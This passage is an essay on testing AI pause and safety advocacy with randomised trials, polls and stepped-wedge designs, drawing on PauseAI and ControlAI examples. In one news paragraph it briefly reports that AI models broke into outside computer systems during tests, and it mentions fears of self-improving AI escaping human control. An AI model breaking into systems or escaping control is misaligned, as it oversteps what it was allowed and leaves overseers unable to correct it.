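Abramovitch complains that funders of AI safety rarely publish cost-effectiveness calculations and rely on vague arguments about how large and valuable the future could be. They may do better in private, but outside donors cannot check. Camille, commenting on the estimate for videos, said that organisations advising donors had so far answered questions about AI safety groups with "well we spoke to an evaluator and they supported that org". Trazzi tried to draw up criteria for judging videos by talking to friends and to someone at Open Philanthropy. His list included production value, accuracy, audience quality and the share of content about safety. A video could score well on all four of these reasonable criteria without changing anyone's behaviour.

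Informal judgement can sometimes work better than a formula, because a funder who knows the people involved may spot a dishonest or badly run group that scores well on viewer-minutes. But informal judgement also tends to favour whoever the funder already knows, as Kaplan warned about animal charities. One of Harrison's readers saw a double standard, because funders spent tens of millions of dollars on technical research with no proof that it would make AI safe, but would not spend tens of thousands on protests.

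The best reason for treating research and advocacy differently is that failed research usually wastes only money, while failed advocacy can make later advocacy harder. Another reader feared that politicians would hear the loudest activists instead of the scientists, and that AI companies would easily rebut the activists' weaker claims. A movement's focus may also drift. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints about AI. PauseAI takes these risks seriously. Da Rui and Fournes list five ways the movement could fail, including becoming associated with violence and gaining a reputation for opposing technology in general, and they name an early warning sign for most of them. They admit that if PauseAI takes money from better projects, the harm is hard to observe.

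The chance of backfire can determine whether a grant is worth making. Suppose a campaign raises support for a bill by two points if it succeeds and lowers it by four if it backfires. With a 20% chance of backfire, the expected change is a gain of 0.8 points (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4). With a 40% chance, it is a loss of 0.4 points. The campaign would report the same number of videos, emails and marchers in either case.

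## Trials that could test AI pause and safety advocacy

News is an especially serious confounder for AI campaigns because companies, governments and rival groups make it almost every week. Campaigners can control for it by choosing at random whom to contact first, then comparing those people over the same weeks with people they haven't contacted yet.

### One statement in a crowded week

On 18 November 2026, a coalition declared in *The MisAnthropic Statement* that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised the statement. According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the signatories included safety researchers, AI ethicists and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could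 escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public.

Suppose a pollster had measured trust in Anthropic on 17 November and again on 25 November, and found that it had fallen four points. The statement could have caused the fall, but so could the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), which came out the same day. Other news could have contributed too. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, in a sale that raised a record $81 billion or more. By 24 November there were also new lawsuits over loss of control of AI systems, and Jensen Huang had returned as head of Nvidia after resigning earlier that month.

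The preceding weeks were also full of AI news. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention to AI risk after 9 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over fears of human extinction and the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic models had broken into outside computer systems during tests, and that the Labour politician Darren Jones wanted a treaty on superintelligence. On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Team Human, a new campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down, started at about the same time. President Trump opposed a slowdown because it might help China.

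The overlap with the share sale was deliberate. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents the statement as a challenge ahead of the sale, presumably because people would be paying attention to the company. Campaigners often choose such moments, which makes their work more visible but its effect harder to measure.

The pollster could also have asked about OpenAI. If trust in both companies fell equally, general news about AI would be the more likely cause. But if only Anthropic lost trust, the pollster couldn't tell whether the statement or the share sale was the cause, since both concerned Anthropic alone.

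A randomised survey that week would have given a clearer answer. The organisers could have shown the statement to half of 3,200 people, shown the rest a neutral text about Anthropic, and asked everyone how much they trusted the company. That is enough people to detect a standardised mean difference of 0.1. The survey would not have shown how many people read the statement outside the study or what investors thought of it.

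### What repeated polls can and cannot show

Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the share who say it does:

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
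| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Almost all of the overall rise came between 2022 and 2023. Pause advocacy and the mass use of ChatGPT both began in that period, so the trend doesn't show how much either contributed. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) notes that Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021, but that difference can't explain a jump that came after 2022.

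Since 2023 the number of campaigns has grown, but overall concern has barely changed. The campaigns may still have worked, because concern might otherwise have fallen as people got used to chatbots. The trend also differed by age, with concern rising by 13 points among adults under 30 and falling by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. A group that campaigns at universities would have as little evidence for claiming credit for the rise as its critics would have for blaming it for the fall.

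Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Any campaign about jobs that ran between the two polls would have appeared to succeed, even if it had no effect.

Comparing answers to different poll questions can suggest a trend that doesn't exist. In late 2024, 36% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race, according to MarketingProfs. In September 2026, 73% told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival. Concern may well have grown, since YouGov found a rise when it repeated its own question in 2025. But these figures don't show that it doubled, because more people will worry that AI could threaten human survival than that it will end the human race. Similarly, YouGov found in May 2026 that 71% thought AI was moving too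 fast, while *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports 64% in an October poll. Because a different organisation ran the second poll, the gap is not evidence of a seven-point fall.

A small change in the alternatives a poll question offers can shift the answers more than a campaign does. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 57% of likely voters wanted to ban a local data centre when the alternative was one without AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the alternative was one with compulsory safeguards. Campaigners who choose their question after seeing the answers could easily find one that makes the campaign look successful, so they should publish the exact wording before a trial starts.

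### Drawing lots for constituencies

Britain's 650 constituencies each elect one MP, which makes them convenient units for a trial. ControlAI could measure how many signatures its briefings add in five steps:

1. List all MPs. Set aside those who have already signed and a few whom the campaign can't afford to leave until later, such as the chairs of important committees.
2. Pair the rest by party, size of majority and whether they have spoken about AI in Parliament, then toss a coin to choose one MP from each pair.
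3. Invite the chosen MPs to a briefing and ask volunteers in their constituencies to write to them. Wait six months before approaching the others.
4. Count signatures, speeches and parliamentary questions about AI in both groups. Whoever classifies the speeches should not know which MPs the campaign approached.
5. Compare everyone in the approached group with everyone in the waiting group, including MPs who refused a meeting.

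An easy mistake in the last step is to compare the waiting group with only the MPs who accepted a meeting. This would bring back the bias that the coin toss removed.

Suppose all 650 MPs take part, with 325 in each group, and 5% of the waiting group sign anyway. With an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% threshold, the smallest difference the trial can detect is:

2.80 × √[(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.11 × 0.89) ÷ 325] ≈ 0.059, or about 6 points

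The approached group would therefore have to reach about 11%, or 36 signatories compared with 16. Setting aside 50 MPs raises the target only to 11.2%.

The number of meetings needed depends on which MPs accept. ControlAI reports that about 48.5% of politicians who did not already support it signed after a meeting. If the MPs who would sign anyway are no more likely than others to accept, a meeting raises an MP's chance of signing from 5% to 48.5%, and the trial needs 14% of MPs to accept (6 ÷ 43.5). If all the MPs who would sign anyway accept, they make up more of the 48.5%, and the trial needs 23% to accept ((5 + 6) ÷ 48.5).

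| Share who sign after a meeting | Share of approached MPs who must accept | Meetings |
|---|---|---|
| 48.5% | 14–23% | 45–74 |
| 35% | 20–31% | 65–102 |
| 25% | 30–44% | 98–143 |

ControlAI held about 160 meetings in 16 months, an average of 60 every six months, although some were with peers and devolved politicians. The trial is feasible if MPs sign after meetings at the rate ControlAI reports. If only a quarter sign, ControlAI would need more staff or a longer trial.

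National news would reach both groups, but it could make any difference between them harder to detect. If a prominent politician's call for a treaty led 15% of the waiting group to sign, almost 24% of the approached group would have to sign for the trial to detect a difference.

American researchers have run similar trials with state legislators. Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, randomly chose which Michigan legislators received calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. The calls raised the probability of a supportive vote by about 12 percentage points, but Michigan has only 148 legislators, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2024), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, worked with lobbyists on four experiments in two state legislatures and found no effect. The British trial would almost certainly detect a 12-point effect,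 so a null result would be strong evidence against an effect that large. But signing is a smaller commitment for an MP than voting, so an effect on signatures might not carry over to legislation.

A trial can also underestimate a campaign's effect because MPs talk to one another. Suppose 5% of MPs would sign without a campaign, 13% of the approached group sign, and they persuade some colleagues, so that 8% of the waiting group sign too. The trial would show a gain of five percentage points, although the campaign raised signing by eight points among the MPs it approached and three among the rest.

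The campaign could measure this spillover by approaching 20% of MPs in a randomly chosen half of the regions and 80% in the other half. If MPs in the waiting group sign more often in the 80% regions, their colleagues are probably influencing them. But Britain has few regions, so the estimate would be imprecise, and MPs could also be influenced by friends in their party from other regions.

### Advertising in randomly chosen places

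A group can test its adverts by running them in some places and not in others. It might choose 200 constituencies that don't border one another, pair similar ones, and advertise in one of each pair for four weeks. Leaving gaps between the constituencies means fewer people will live in one and see an advert in another. Britain bans political advertising on television and radio, so the group would have to use posters, newspapers and the internet.

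Opinion is a poor main outcome here because few people watch an advert to the end, so a survey of everyone in the area would mostly cover people who hadn't seen the whole advert. Emails to MPs are cheaper to count and start from a low level. Suppose residents of an average constituency use the group's tool to send 10 emails in four weeks, with a standard deviation of 8 between constituencies. With 100 constituencies in each group, the trial can detect a rise of 2.80 × 8 × √(2 ÷ 100) ≈ 3.2 emails, from 10 to about 13.

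The Siliconversations video produced at least one email for every 40 views, but its viewers had chosen to watch the channel. If strangers respond at a tenth of that rate, each constituency needs about 1,270 completed views. At 50 cents a view, the adverts would cost about $63,000 in total. A large funder could afford that, and it is much cheaper than polling hundreds of thousands of people.

In 2006, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues randomised when television adverts for the governor of Texas began in each media market and how many ran, while pollsters interviewed about 1,000 voters a day (*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, 2011). The heaviest advertising raised support for the governor by roughly five points, but most of the gain soon disappeared, and a survey a few weeks after the adverts ended would have found almost no effect.

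Online adverts may do less. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of an eight-month, $8.9 million advertising campaign against Donald Trump. The campaign had no detectable effect on overall turnout. Turnout rose by an estimated 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and fell by an estimated 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. AI campaigners should plan for small effects, and check whether adverts that do little on average move different groups in opposite directions.

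### Starting a campaign in random order

Most campaigns can't begin everywhere at once. If a group randomly chooses the order in which places start, the later places serve as a comparison for the earlier ones, and every place eventually gets the campaign. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial.

PauseAI US is organising volunteers to meet congressional offices in their home districts. Suppose it has volunteers in 120 districts and trains those in 20 new districts each month, in random order. After three months, when volunteers are active in half the districts, PauseAI US can compare how many representatives in each half have spoken about AI risk or co-sponsored a relevant bill.

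This design works well in weeks like that of 18 November. If residents of the average active district send 30 letters in an ordinary week and those of the average waiting district send 22, the difference is eight. If national news adds 10 letters in each district, the figures become 40 and 32, and the difference is still eight. A simple before-and-after comparison would have included the extra 10 letters in the volunteers' estimated effect.

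The calculation fails if the news has a stronger effect where volunteers are ready to use it. The news might then add 18 letters in active districts and 10 in waiting ones, and the difference would grow to 16. The volunteers would have caused that difference, but only in an unusual week, so the group should report ordinary and unusual weeks separately.

Volunteers also improve with practice. A co-founder of PauseAI Australia spent about six hours on a first email to a politician. Volunteers there now share tested templates and can take an experienced colleague to their first meeting. Districts that start in month six may therefore get a better campaign than those that started in month one. PauseAI US would have to decide in advance whether to measure the average effect over the whole period or the effect of the campaign in its final form.

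In *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) randomised timing in a similar way. They persuaded 48 mostly small news outlets to publish articles on agreed subjects in randomly chosen weeks. Over a week, the articles added about 13,000 Twitter posts on the broader subject, equal to about 63% of a normal day's volume. AI safety groups that supply articles to newspapers could copy this design almost exactly, though some of the extra posts could be hostile.

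### Questioning the same people around a march

A group can't limit a national march to half the country to create a comparison group, but it knows the date in advance and can plan a panel survey around it. Researchers should survey the same people two or three weeks before the march, in the week after it, and six months later. The first survey should cover several political subjects and not name the group, so that it doesn't prompt people to look out for the march.

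Surveys that measure a march's effect should also include placebo outcomes, which are opinions the march can't plausibly have changed. Suppose support for a pause rises by three points more among people who heard about the march than among everyone else. If their support for cheaper rail fares also rises by two points more, people who follow the news were probably changing their views on many things, and the march may have caused only about one point of the difference. The placebo topic has to interest a similar audience and have no connection to AI. Data centres would be a bad choice, because a speaker at the march might mention them.

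A survey can also ask whether people have heard of an invented protest. Those who say yes are guessing or trying to look informed, and their share of the sample shows how far to trust the answers about the real protest.

The panels around the Grand National and M25 protests are the closest published examples, but they relied on people who happened to hear about a protest. A panel on an AI march could improve on this by sending everyone a short news summary the next morning and including a real article about the march for a random half of them. About 3,200 people would be enough to detect an SMD of 0.1 among those assigned the article, if nearly all of them read it.

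*Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) used a placebo conversation to solve a similar problem. Canvassers in Florida talked to some voters about prejudice against transgender people and to others about recycling, so the researchers could compare people who had all opened the door. One conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice for at least three months. The reduction was larger than the fall in average prejudice against gay people in the US between 1998 and 2012. The effects of personal conversations may therefore last longer than those of television adverts, and PauseAI's volunteers could test such conversations on doorsteps.

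### Effects beyond the reach of a trial

None of these designs can show whether advocacy will bring about a treaty, since there would be only one to study. A trial can test whether meetings win signatures or letters change legislators' votes, but someone still has to judge how much those gains raise the chance of a treaty.

That judgement can matter more than anything a trial measures. One person considering a donation to PauseAI, which does not operate in the US or China, guessed that a treaty is three times as likely to succeed if American policymakers start it than if Australian policymakers do. The person admitted having no evidence for this number and not knowing where to find any. If the right figure is 30 times, even a very successful Australian trial might be a poor reason to fund campaigning there. But three might be too high if Australia could join other middle powers in proposing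 a treaty that neither superpower wanted to suggest first.

Slow effects are also hard to measure because they may appear long after a trial ends. A student who attends a talk in 2026 might become a legislator in 2040. A trial that approaches its waiting group after six months also loses its comparison group at that point. A campaign could leave 50 constituencies alone for two years, but it would miss opportunities there, and national publicity would reach them anyway.

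Researchers can partly test claims about rare events if they prepare beforehand. PauseAI wants a movement ready to act when a disaster or scandal makes politicians willing to listen. Critics doubt that this requires years of small protests, and point to large protests over internet freedom and a German railway station that seemed to start without such a build-up. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US replied that organisers had usually laid the groundwork earlier, even if it was not visible. Case studies are unlikely to settle this, because almost any large protest draws on some earlier organisation.

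A campaign that starts local groups in random order would provide better evidence. If half of 120 towns had had a group by 9 September, researchers could have compared how many people in towns with and without one wrote to politicians after Coxon resigned. Researchers can't schedule such an event, but they can keep records that will be useful when one happens. Results from a resignation might not apply to an event that closed borders, brought down a government or killed thousands of people.

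### Looking for harm before it appears

A group that counts only supporters in its trial can miss a backlash. Suppose a campaign raises support for a pause from 40% to 44% and opposition from 20% to 26%, because fewer people are undecided. The pause side's lead has shrunk from 20 points to 18, even though support rose. Researchers should register strong opposition as an outcome alongside support, and in a trial with MPs they should count speeches and votes against AI safety measures.

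Trials should also measure which issues matter most to people. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll in which 27% of US voters thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A campaign that convinced more people of the risk without making AI a higher priority for them might have little effect on an election. Trials should count real signatures too, since a political message can make people more favourable to government action but less willing to sign anything.

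Trials need to measure partisan division separately, because a bill that one party adopts as its cause may lose votes in the other. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). Since then the gap has closed, and Democrats have begun to be more concerned than Republicans.

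| US poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited, June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| More concerned than excited, June 2026 | 56% | 49% |
| AI is moving too fast, May 2026 | 77% | 68% |
| Risks of AI are very serious, September 2026 | 53% | 29% |

The last row comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), and its 24-point gap between the parties is far wider than the gaps on most policies. The AI Policy Institute found that the parties differed by only two to six points on its main safety proposals, so division over AI in general may not yet have spread to particular rules. Since the gap is changing anyway, researchers need a comparison group to tell whether a campaign is widening it. They also need a large sample, because measuring the difference between a campaign's effects on two equally sized groups takes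 about four times as many people as measuring an average effect of the same size.

A trial of one group's tactics should also measure support for moderate groups, to detect any radical flank effect, in which a radical group's actions change support for moderate ones. Groups should also record which volunteers leave. If an angry message attracts 100 recruits and drives away 40 experienced organisers, it would look successful if the group counted only sign-ups, even though the group might be able to do less. Former volunteers rarely say why they left unless asked, so the group should arrange in advance for an outsider to interview them.

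### Who ends up using the movement

Campaigners can also build political support and then lose control of it. In mid-2026, a reader of PauseAI's appeal for funds passed on an argument from a private discussion that public anger about AI is valuable to skilled politicians and companies. Because the people now organising it have little political experience, the argument went, more capable players may redirect it towards aims the organisers never chose.

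The argument's historical example is the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the US created in 1887 to protect the public from railway companies. On this account, the railways later used it partly to suppress competition. AI companies might do something similar by forming a consortium for self-regulation and winning seats on the body that decides which research is allowed. They could then block their rivals and exempt their own work as safety research. The public would believe it had won a pause, while the most dangerous projects continued with less competition.

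PauseAI accepted that the danger was real, but said it applied mainly to loose crowds that share a grievance without a clear demand. It described several defences:

- a specific demand, with a detailed policy behind it, so that members can see when somebody has weakened it;
- power divided between national leaders and local chapters, so that nobody can take over the movement by winning over one person;
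- training that teaches members to expect attempts to mislead them;
- independence from political parties.

In an example from a director of PauseAI Australia, a volunteer proposed guidelines for ethical investment in AI. Within minutes, a colleague from another country who had experience with climate campaigns warned that companies could use the guidelines for the AI equivalent of greenwashing.

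Other readers objected that even a captured regulator might slow the AI race, and that it should be compared with no regulation at all. This is a fair answer to anyone who would give up campaigning altogether, but a weaker one to the suggestion that private diplomacy would be safer than a mass movement, since a small group of negotiators has no mass following that others could redirect. However, negotiators can also be captured, and fewer people would be watching them.

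PauseAI's defences are sensible, but one colleague's alertness is weak evidence that they work. PauseAI could test them by sending a random half of its members a faithful summary of a proposed treaty, and the other half the same summary with an exemption for safety research that companies approve themselves. If members endorse both equally often, they haven't noticed the loophole, and PauseAI needs better training. It should tell everyone about the test afterwards. To get evidence from outside the movement, PauseAI could register in advance which clauses a bill must contain to count as a success, and have an outside lawyer check its allies' bills for them.

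### Whether campaigners should wait for the results

Campaigners spend much of their time on letters, meetings, adverts and leaflets, and repeat them often enough to test. Elmore has argued that nobody will ever establish by experiment what makes a social movement succeed, and prefers to act on a model of social change drawn from history. The argument is right about whole movements, but it doesn't apply to these activities.

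The stronger case against trials is that they use up money and time. Suppose a group can choose between adverts and meetings. Adverts reliably win 20 signatures for every $100,000. Meetings win either 40 or 10 for the same money, and the group thinks both figures are equally likely. A $100,000 trial would show which figure is right but win no signatures.

| Total budget | Signatures if the group chooses meetings now | Expected signatures if it runs the trial first |
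|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 75 | 60 |
| $600,000 | 150 | 150 |
| $1 million | 250 | 270 |

The trial breaks even at $600,000, about what PauseAI spent in its first three years. Real trials are less conclusive than this one, so the true threshold would be higher. But several groups can use the same result, so a trial is a better purchase for a funder that supports many of them than for any single group. A group with only four months of funding gains nothing from a result that takes six months to arrive.

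Choosing MPs at random sacrifices much less when a group lacks the staff to meet them all. ControlAI can hold about 60 meetings in six months whether it picks MPs at random or by judgement, so most of the MPs assigned to wait would have waited anyway. Random selection does lose the chance to start with the most promising MPs, but ControlAI can limit that loss by meeting the most important few regardless and randomizing the rest.

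Campaigners can also decide beforehand when to abandon a trial. For example, if the government schedules a vote on superintelligence in month four of a six-month trial, they should approach every MP immediately. They would still have four months of comparison data, and they would not risk losing the vote for the sake of the trial.

Even a small chapter can start by testing leaflets. A volunteer could print two versions, one about extinction and one about jobs, shuffle them together and give each version its own sign-up link. If 2% of people sign up from one version and 4% from the other, about 2,300 leaflets in total would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A few months later, the volunteer could check which recruits were still turning up.
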